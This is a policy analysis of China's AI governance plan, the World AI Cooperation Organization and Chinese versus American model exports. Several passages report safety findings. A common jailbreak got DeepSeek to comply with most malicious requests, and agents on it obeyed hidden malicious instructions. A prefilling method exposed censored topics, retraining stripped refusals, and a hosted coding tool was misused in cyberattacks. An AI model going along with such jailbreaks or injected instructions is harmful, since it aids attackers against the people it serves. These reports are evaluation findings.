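Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The Initiative is a statement of principles, and *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two: that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and that they should develop AI as a global public good under the United Nations (UN) so that poorer countries can catch up. The magazine India's World adds that China wanted international cooperation to balance innovation with safety.

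Sovereignty here means that each government decides which AI systems to allow and how to regulate them. That appeals to governments that resent rules written in Washington or Brussels. It also suits Beijing, because a norm against judging other countries' AI policies would shield China's censorship from criticism.

China took these ideas to the UN in 2024. Basu recounts that the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The resolution mainly concerned capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. Consensus implies that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, but it is weak evidence of any further agreement, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations and governments give up very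 little by supporting them.

China and Zambia also lead a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which consists of eighty countries and UN entities and holds seminars and other events. The plan for a new organisation sped up after the two countries promoted capacity building at UN headquarters in New York, according to the Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global.

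### The thirteen points

Premier Li Qiang presented the Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), has thirteen points, each a paragraph of fairly general aims. The points fall roughly into four groups.

| Subject | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1, 2, 3, 9, 12 | Wider use of AI in industry and public services; joint research; training and other help for developing countries |
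| Infrastructure, data and standards | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Data centres, networks and clean power; open-source platforms; shared data; energy efficiency; technical standards |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment and testing; sharing information about threats; tracing misuse |
| Institutions | 11, 13 | The UN as the main forum; exchanges among companies, researchers and governments |

Ten of the thirteen points are therefore mainly about spreading AI and building what it runs on. Safety also comes up outside point 10. Under point 9, governments should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in healthcare, education and transport, and point 5 includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Those guidelines would matter a good deal for Chinese developers, who release many of the leading open-weight models, but the plan includes nothing about what a developer would have to do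 before releasing one.

The plan is quite conventional on institutions. Point 11 describes the UN as the "main channel" for this work and backs two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both have since started work, and all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in 2026 for the dialogue's first session, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

### Standards, testing and mutual recognition

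In Point 8, on standards, China's government supports more dialogue among national standards bodies and a role for three international ones: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It wants industry to help write and revise standards faster in areas including security and ethics. It also wants the standards to be interoperable, which allows countries' standards to differ as long as products that follow them can work together.

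None of this requires countries to use Chinese standards. But point 8 lists ethics among the subjects for technical standards, which could revive the dispute over policy choices in the ITU's facial-recognition draft.

Point 4 contains a vaguer but potentially more important idea, a "unified computing power standard system". This might only mean a common way to measure what a data centre can do. If it also covered how chips and software connect, it could determine how easily a buyer of Chinese hardware could add American hardware later. Lu and Winter-Levy raised the same concern about Chinese data centres abroad.

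Point 10 comes closest to a safety standard. It aims for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". To get there, governments and developers would assess risks promptly and sort AI systems into categories and tiers. They would build a system for testing and evaluation, share information about risks and threats, and prepare emergency responses. They would also improve the security of training data and invest in making AI systems easier to interpret.

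A tiered system could put the strictest rules on the most capable models, but the plan does not define any tiers, name a dangerous ability that developers should test for, or specify a test result that should stop a release. Point 10 is at best an agreement to look for a safety standard, because it sets no requirement.

The plan leaves open how countries would share information about threats. If a government discovered a way around a model's safeguards, warning other governments would help them, but the warning could also teach attackers the method. Countries would have to agree on what to share, how quickly and with whom. The United States and China also suspect each other of using AI for cyberattacks, so each would hesitate to reveal what it knew.

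The Global AI Governance Action Plan also proposes exploring "traceability management systems" for AI services to prevent misuse. Such a system might record which service produced a piece of text or which account asked for it. Investigators could use these records to find someone who had used a model to write malicious software, but a government could also use them to find the author of a political joke. The plan promises privacy protection but sets no limits on who could consult the records or why.

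Traceability is also harder to ensure with open-weight models. The supplier of a hosted model can log every request, but someone who runs their own copy can turn logging off. Many foreign users get Chinese AI as open weights, so the measure might cover only a small part of China's own exports.

Point 12, on capacity building, includes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" in a list of things that leading AI countries might do for developing ones, between joint laboratories and training programmes. Mutual recognition means that one country agrees to accept another's safety test or certificate. Developers would not have to repeat tests in every market, and a country without its own testers would have some assurance about the models it imports. That assurance may be why the idea appears under capacity building and not under safety.

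For such an agreement to work, governments would first have to settle what a test measures and how good a result must be. They would then need to trust the laboratories that run it and have a way to challenge certificates they doubted. The plan proposes none of this, and a "platform" could be little more than a website where agencies post their results.

Much would also depend on who takes part. If American and Chinese agencies accepted each other's tests, AI governance would be much less likely to fragment. An arrangement limited to China's partners could make fragmentation more likely. It could also spread Chinese standards without any government writing them into law, because a ministry without its own experts would probably accept whatever certificate came with the model.

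Mutually recognised AI standards also have support outside China. Caixin Global reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in Shanghai in July 2026, called for such standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, grounded in international law. He did not call for any particular organisation to lead the effort, and an agreement on liability would go well beyond what China had proposed.

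### A plan without obligations

The Action Plan has no signatories, deadlines or budget, and nobody is assigned to check whether it is followed. Most sentences begin with "we need to" or "we encourage", and it is rarely clear who "we" are. Point 12 comes closest to assigning a task, with China encouraging leading AI countries to help developing ones.

Like China's plan, America's AI Action Plan was not law, but it assigned tasks to particular departments, and an executive order issued the same day turned part of it into a programme. The Chinese plan contains no instructions for Chinese exporters, so a Chinese company could sell an untested model to a foreign hospital without breaking any promise its government made in July 2025.

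The plan could still be useful to a determined buyer. A health ministry negotiating with a Chinese supplier could quote point 9 and ask to see a safety assessment, and the supplier might find it awkward to refuse. But the ministry could not appeal to Beijing to enforce the point, so it would have to rely on its own bargaining power.

### WAICO's founding agreement

Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the same day as the plan. Basu wrote in May 2026 that the proposal gave few administrative details. According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, no country had formally announced before the signing ceremony that it would join. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of 28 other governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the annual World AI Conference opened.

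China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN. Its general aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC lists three more specific priorities:

- building capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research;
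- matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, strengthening industrial cooperation and supporting open-source projects;
- helping the UN carry out its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and its development goals.

The organisation has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. It can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so members could create one on safety testing without renegotiating the agreement.

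According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the Council meets in plenary session and needs at least two-thirds of all member states for a quorum. It decides by consensus or, if that proves impossible "after every effort has been exhausted", by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. The Council also elects a chairperson, with attention to geographical balance, but the agreement does not define the chair's powers.

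By the end of July, 37 countries had signed. If all of them become full members, 25 must attend before the Council can decide anything. If only 25 attend, 17 of them, fewer than half the members, could pass a decision. China could not block a decision alone under this rule, though it may have a good deal of informal influence as the founder and host. Magliveras expects that the article on voting may cause problems early on.

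Published accounts differ on how much WAICO will deal with standards. SESEC's three priorities do not mention them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions, followed by making systems interoperable and supporting open source. India's World also includes technical standards in WAICO's mandate.

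Members could harmonise standards, bringing different national ones into line, by recommending an existing text, without needing the power to impose it. These accounts mention no inspectors, no certificates and no penalties for a member that ignores a recommendation. Members could come to agree on a safety test through WAICO, but each government would apparently have to put the test into its own law and enforce it there.

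Some practical arrangements are also unclear. The foreign ministry called the signatories founding members but did not announce when the agreement would enter into force or how many countries must ratify it first. Outsiders also know little about the funding, as the researcher Veronika Blablová noted in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). If China pays most of the costs, other members may find it hard to vote against its wishes.

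### Who signed and who stayed out

The first 29 signatories came from four regions, and eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The table follows SESEC's list, which places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
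| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

More countries may have joined since then. A Chinese official privately described plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in developing countries, according to *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's land and population, but China alone accounts for more than a third of that population.

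The August list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or any EU member. It also lacks several countries that China might have hoped to attract, including Nigeria, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not signed either, although they belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Oman is the only Arab Gulf state on the list. The other Gulf governments may have stayed off it because of their interest in American chips, but other countries may have had different reasons. India, for example, has disputes with China that have nothing to do with AI.

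Attendance at the conference was much broader than WAICO membership. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke about online scams and human trafficking and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence. Thailand did not sign the WAICO agreement, so a government could evidently work with China on AI without joining.

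A month before the ceremony, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, predicted in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that the membership would lean towards developing countries that were largely absent from Western-led bodies. They expected no political or values-based condition for joining, and little overlap with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group founded in 2020 whose members commit to human rights and shared democratic values.

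The first two predictions have held. Any state can join WAICO, and its signatories range from democratic Brazil to military-dominated Myanmar. The third prediction has mostly held, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and GPAI. These three governments evidently see no contradiction between GPAI's democratic commitments and WAICO's open membership, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea of two closed camps.

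Guey and colleagues nevertheless interpret WAICO as the first organisation built to anchor a second "pole" in AI governance. To support this, they scored fifteen international bodies and documents from 0 to 1 on how much each emphasised five themes. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. The proposed WAICO scored +2.0, the UN's new panel and dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2.0.

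The scores are a reasonable guide to what different bodies emphasise, but a poor guide to safety. An organisation that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, would also score +2.0. The formula treats safety and development as opposites, although a country can want both. The researchers assigned the scores themselves without formally checking whether other readers would agree, and they had to judge WAICO by its declared intentions.

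### Training, cooperation centres and matchmaking

At the conference, Xi announced that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China would also develop AI application centres with regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union and a group of Latin American and Caribbean states. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), reported that China also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that warns of dangerous weather.

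The training offer is modest. A thousand places a year, spread evenly over a hundred developing countries, would be ten officials or engineers from each. That could still matter in a small ministry where three or four people write the AI rules. But the announcement does not specify a curriculum, and the seminars could teach anything from basic programming to Chinese content regulation, so it is unclear what norms the trainees will learn.

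Much of this work had begun before WAICO existed. China and the BRICS countries set up a centre for AI development in Shanghai in January 2025, and Basu mentions another with Laos. A Fudan University researcher writing for the Chinese-run World Internet Conference (2026) reported new training courses for ASEAN, Central Asian and Arab countries since the start of that year.

WAICO's matchmaking role is the one most directly connected to exports. It would connect, for example, a ministry that wants an AI system for its clinics with companies that could supply one, much as American officials show foreign buyers a list of approved packages. Chinese companies would presumably win a large share of the business, since few other members have an AI industry that exports much. WAICO could also use matchmaking to promote safety by listing only products that had passed an agreed test, but SESEC's account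 of the priorities includes no such requirement.

China also does not appear to reserve its help for members. Xi addressed the offer to developing countries, and regional groups such as the Arab League and the African Union include many states that have not signed, so a government can stay out of WAICO and still send officials to Shanghai. This makes the offer more generous but gives China very little leverage through membership. China has also so far attached no published rules to the training, the centres or the weather tool.

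WAICO's visible activity in its first weeks was mainly adding signatories. SESEC reported in August that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had already offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. It is unclear whether the Council has since approved a budget, hired staff or begun work on standards, and one month is too little time to judge a new international organisation fairly.

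### Why governments might want WAICO

At the conference, Secretary-General Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Tokayev praised China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI.

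Participating governments also made practical requests. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Tokayev wanted governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and proposed a "digital bridge" with China.

The comparison by Guey and colleagues supports the view that existing organisations had neglected these demands. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies and documents they examined centred on development, whereas six of the other seven did. WAICO's stated first priority, capacity building, matches what its members were asking for.

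Whether it can meet the demand is much less certain. Training and weather warnings do not provide the computing power that Hun Manet asked for, and China makes fewer AI chips than its own companies want to buy. Open-weight models help, because nobody needs China's permission to keep using a copy, but a country still needs hardware to run them.

The United States may have made China's offer more attractive. WAICO was founded about a month after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic cut foreign customers off from two leading models. Blablová thinks rapid changes in American policy could make China look like the more stable and predictable partner. China had proposed WAICO a year earlier, but the order gave hesitant governments a fresh example of the risk of relying on one supplier.

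### Sovereignty and human rights

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, sees a more troubling purpose. He argues in the CEIAS collection that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" would free governments from human rights law when they control information. WAICO can advance that idea without replacing existing institutions, by gathering governments, training officials and shaping standards until Chinese practices seem normal. Its members can then promote those practices in more influential organisations.

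The Action Plan gives this argument some support. Respect for national sovereignty is one of its opening principles. It also covers privacy, bias and the rights and interests of women and children, but it never uses the words "human rights" or mentions freedom of expression. It also doesn't mention that governments themselves might misuse AI. That is a serious omission, given that the plan promotes AI for public services and "smart cities" and given the record of Chinese surveillance exports.

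Caster also believes that China prefers institutions run by governments to those where companies and civil society have a say. The documents offer mixed evidence for this. Point 13 of the plan endorses a "multi-stakeholder" model, with roles for companies, think tanks and researchers. But WAICO's members are states, and SESEC's description of observer status covers only other states and intergovernmental organisations. A human rights group would need to take part in some other way, perhaps through a working group.

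Neither document requires a member to censor anything or to copy Chinese law. A principle of sovereignty would protect a member that chose strong rights for its citizens as well as one that chose a firewall. Caster's argument is about gradual influence, so the texts alone cannot disprove it. Testing it would require knowing what the seminars teach and whether officials who attend them later write different rules. Greitens's work on police training shows how hard such effects are to measure, even when the number of agreements is known.

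Chatham House points to a related ambiguity in China's safety policy. China wants to keep AI under human control and prevent models from training themselves beyond anyone's control, an aim that many Western safety researchers share. In his speech Xi also backed laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. But human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees both internet censorship and AI rules. Other governments could adopt the safety aim without this form of political control, but a training course run by Chinese regulators might teach them together.

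### Existing projects and the spread of norms

Blablová doubts that WAICO is mainly a body for setting norms. On present evidence, she describes it as an "institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally". This fits the record well, since the centres and courses had begun earlier, and the new pledges came from the Chinese government and could have gone ahead without a treaty.

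Blablová suggests that WAICO could still help China by widening its circle of partners, creating a standing group of supporters at the UN and opening channels for Chinese AI. Guey and colleagues similarly call WAICO "a caucus with an address". Its value as a caucus is limited because its 37 countries make up less than a fifth of the UN's members. To pass anything in the General Assembly, China would need support from many countries outside WAICO, as it had in 2024.

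Blablová also expects that norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, much as Erie and Streinz argued about data governance. So far this is only a prediction about WAICO, because the organisation has not yet been shown to generate sales that would not have happened otherwise.

If Blablová is right, the quality of Chinese safety testing matters more than the wording of point 10. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter tests of the models its members adopt, but it could also spread those weaknesses faster if it concentrates on matching buyers with suppliers and leaves testing for later. Members have reason to ask for tests, since their own hospitals and ministries would bear the harm.

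### How far membership means agreement

Basu's observation in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions is now out of date. Within three months, 36 other governments had signed up to WAICO, including large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

The broader doubt, that these countries would align fully with China's state-centred vision, has held up better. Basu thinks many of them are open to that vision but also see value in human rights safeguards, and want to deal with China, the EU and the United States at once. Joining WAICO does not force them to choose, since the published accounts of the agreement describe no obligation to buy Chinese technology, leave another organisation or reject a foreign safety test.

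Several signatories already work with both sides. Kazakhstan has offered WAICO a regional office, yet it built its first supercomputer with Nvidia parts that needed American approval. Brazil belongs to both GPAI and WAICO. Malaysia and Kenya have also signed and still deal with American suppliers. By joining, governments like these may get training and some influence over an organisation that could become important, while giving up fairly little.

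Joining WAICO requires little of a country, so the membership list is poor evidence of fragmentation. The evidence would be stronger if WAICO adopted its own safety tests and members then refused to accept American or European ones. Members could instead use the organisation to press China to carry out its proposal for mutual recognition. Seventeen votes may be enough to pass a decision, so a group of countries that buy AI technology from both the United States and China could put the proposal on the Council's agenda, if they were willing to test how much independence China allows them.

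## Rules inside the models: Chinese open weights and American hosted services

Joining WAICO commits a government to very little, so Chinese rules may be more likely to reach other countries through the models people there use. Training shapes what a model will discuss and what it refuses, and a foreign clinic or ministry that adopts the model also adopts this behavior. How long the behavior lasts depends on who can change the model after delivery. The supplier of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once, while anyone with enough skill and computing power can change their own copy of an open-weight model.

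Many leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are hosted, so it is easy to blame or credit a country for something that comes from the type of release. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three large Chinese developers, keep some models closed, and OpenAI and Nvidia have released open weights.

### Chinese rules on what a model may answer

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their systems from producing content that incites subversion or harms national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

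In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee turned these duties into tests in the document TC260-003. A provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

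The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and breaches of privacy. Some matter to users anywhere, but few concern the severe harms that safety standards address. The document lists malicious software and biological weapons as dangers providers should watch for, but it sets no test for either.

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they neither bind nor protect a user in Nairobi. They still affect that user indirectly, because a company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, needs a model that complies with the rules at home and has little reason to pay for a separate foreign version. This resembles Bradford's Brussels effect, though the Chinese rules cover politics as well as product quality.

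### Political refusals, by language

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. They took the questions from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models each refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they tended to write less and make more errors. They also refused more often than the American models when the questions were in English.

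CAISI, the American testing body, found a much larger difference between languages when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It measured the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that the model agreed with when asked about them. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, as high as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored only 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic.

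These results are compatible, because the studies tested different models and one counted refusals while the other counted agreement. Together they suggest that the effect on foreign users varies a good deal. A Chinese-speaking newspaper editor in Southeast Asia using Kimi K2 Thinking would encounter far more of it than an official in Cairo using the same model in Arabic. Both studies asked about China, so they provide no evidence on whether these models slant answers about subjects such as a Kenyan election, a bias that would worry most buyers more.

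Running a model offline removes some of the censorship. In January 2025, WIRED compared DeepSeek's R1 in the company's own app with copies running elsewhere, including on a reporter's computer. The app had a filter that could stop or replace an answer. The other copies had no such filter, but they still gave slanted answers on some subjects because part of the censorship was in the weights.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the subjects a model has learned to avoid. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning, which led it to list those subjects. They tested the method on an American model whose developers had published what it should refuse, and the method found 31 of 36 topics. When they used it on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, the model listed many political topics that are sensitive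 in China. DeepSeek had made this version by training Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, on R1's answers. A buyer can therefore get a model built on American weights that refuses to discuss topics sensitive in China.

Further training can remove most political refusals. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 in early 2025 with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics and published the result as R1 1776. Rager and colleagues found the 70-billion-parameter version largely free of political refusals, but some returned when they tested a quantised copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. Organisations with few chips often run quantised models, so a ministry that downloads an "uncensored" version should test the exact copy it plans to use.

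A buyer can thus change the political rules in an open-weight model. A company like Perplexity can easily afford to do this, but a small ministry may not be able to. If someone else has published a retrained version, the ministry can use that instead, though either way it would first have to notice the problem.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI belongs to NIST, part of the same Commerce Department that promotes American AI exports. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in autumn 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also found that with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12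 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

CAISI has consistently rated Chinese models as less capable than the best American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. In one hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But CAISI also reported that Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test and outscored gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks it reported. The gap therefore looks partly like one between open and hosted models.

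CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. The British institute's participation makes the result harder to dismiss as American advertising. The figures in the table come from UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American average on the first test, which comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model.

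| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: writing attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated attack on a company network of 32 steps | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on a target in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. It completed a full attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and was designed to have a way through, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

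The comparison measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American hosted models, which stay on in the public versions. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses. The result also shows which rules had reached foreign users, since Moonshot's earlier model had plenty of political censorship, at least in Chinese, while Kimi K3 would still work on an attack.

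Chinese models do better in independent rankings of general ability. Chatham House noted in August that Kimi K3 stood third on the Vals Index, a private company's ranking, behind two of Anthropic's models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3's successor above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October. These rankings do not contradict the July assessment, which covered only hacking, but they suggest that CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a poor guide to Chinese models released later in the year.

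A foreign government can check both sides' claims. It can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but to inspect an American hosted model to the same depth, it would need the supplier's help or something like the evaluations toolkit that IFP proposed.

### Reach without control

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which is a cheap way for a Chinese company short of chips to reach foreign users. Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads. But releasing a model's weights does not guarantee popularity. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the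 same age.

In exchange, the developer gives up control of the copies. If researchers discover a new way around Kimi K3's safeguards, Moonshot can fix the version on its own servers that day. It can only offer the fix to people running their own copies, and a criminal has no reason to install it. Moonshot also cannot see what people ask those copies to do, so it may never learn that someone has used one to break into a hospital's computers. The Chinese government cannot get this information by ordering Moonshot to provide it, because Moonshot does not have it.

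A third party that runs an open-weight model for others has some control over how they use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, the weights alone would take up 1.5 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most hospitals and ministries would have to rent the model from a cloud company, which could keep logs, add filters and close accounts. That company might be American or local, and it would apply its own rules or those of the country where it operates.

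Developers have more lasting influence over what a model learns before release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Every copy has this limit, and undoing it takes more work than deleting a filter. But Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so foreign users still received a much more capable hacking tool than they had in July.

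A licence can also forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find out about a breach and then sue. Meta's licence for Llama banned military uses, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military intelligence tool on an early version of the model. Meta said this broke its terms, but it had no way to take the weights back. Moonshot has just as little control over copies of its open-weight models abroad.

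### Beijing's limits on exporting models

China's government began to seek more control over advanced AI models in 2026. For about a month before early July, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cited three people who knew of the talks. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under national security law. Two of the sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

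A summary of a May meeting of legal experts, published in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court, hinted at how such limits could work. Developers would make a simple filing for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. They would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China or not release them at all. The consultations continued into late July and included chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

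The proposal that followed was much milder. On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, and took comments until 15 November. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. In answers to reporters carried by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), the Commerce Ministry explained how the rules would treat the main ways of taking a model abroad:

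| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment of a restricted model under the draft |
|---|---|
| Releasing it as open source | Automatic licence, nearly immediate |
| Installing it on a foreign customer's own machines | Export licence |
| Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Offering it through an app, website or other hosted service | Not covered |

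The draft would therefore put the heaviest burden on private sales, such as the sale of a model to a foreign bank that wanted to run it in its own building. A free public release would get a licence almost automatically, even though it gives up more control. These rules make more sense as a way for Beijing to know which technology is leaving while protecting the popularity of Chinese open weights than as a way to prevent dangerous models from spreading.

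Some of the stated reasons concern safety. The ministry wants to ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, because terrorists or other groups could use it against power grids and government systems. It would also restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. But in its answers, the ministry did not explain how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can also write attack code, or mention any test that a model must pass before release.

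An interim measure took effect at once and applies until the final list is in force. Companies must register before exporting any of the technologies and name the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and licensing abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, under the new system on 4 November, the date it had promised.

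The draft also gives the Chinese government some leverage. The ministry promised "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for exports that WAICO members need to build capacity, share technology and make rules together. China's earlier offers of training gave members no such advantage. The leverage is still weak, because the ministry did not make the help depend on how a member tests or uses AI, and a government that is refused a licence can often download an open-weight model anyway.

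### How American suppliers enforce their rules

Companies that host their models can enforce rules on every request. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid uses such as developing weapons or attacking computer systems. The companies run automated checks, investigate suspicious accounts and close them. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts as it identified them and warned the victims where appropriate. This limited the damage, but the attackers had already succeeded in a few cases. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier would have been monitoring its use.

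These policies are private contracts, so a company can rewrite them without asking its customers' governments, and customers who disagree can do little except leave. But the policies contain something close to safety rules, which the published chip agreements and the American AI Exports Program lack. For example, a hospital in Brazil that rents an American model must follow the company's ban on certain dangerous uses, which the US government did not write.

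Regional bans restrict access by location or ownership rather than conduct. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. This rule can exclude a careful Chinese-owned firm in Singapore but not a reckless firm with other owners, which can keep its access until it breaks the usage policy. Customers can get around regional bans by hiding their location or buying through resellers.

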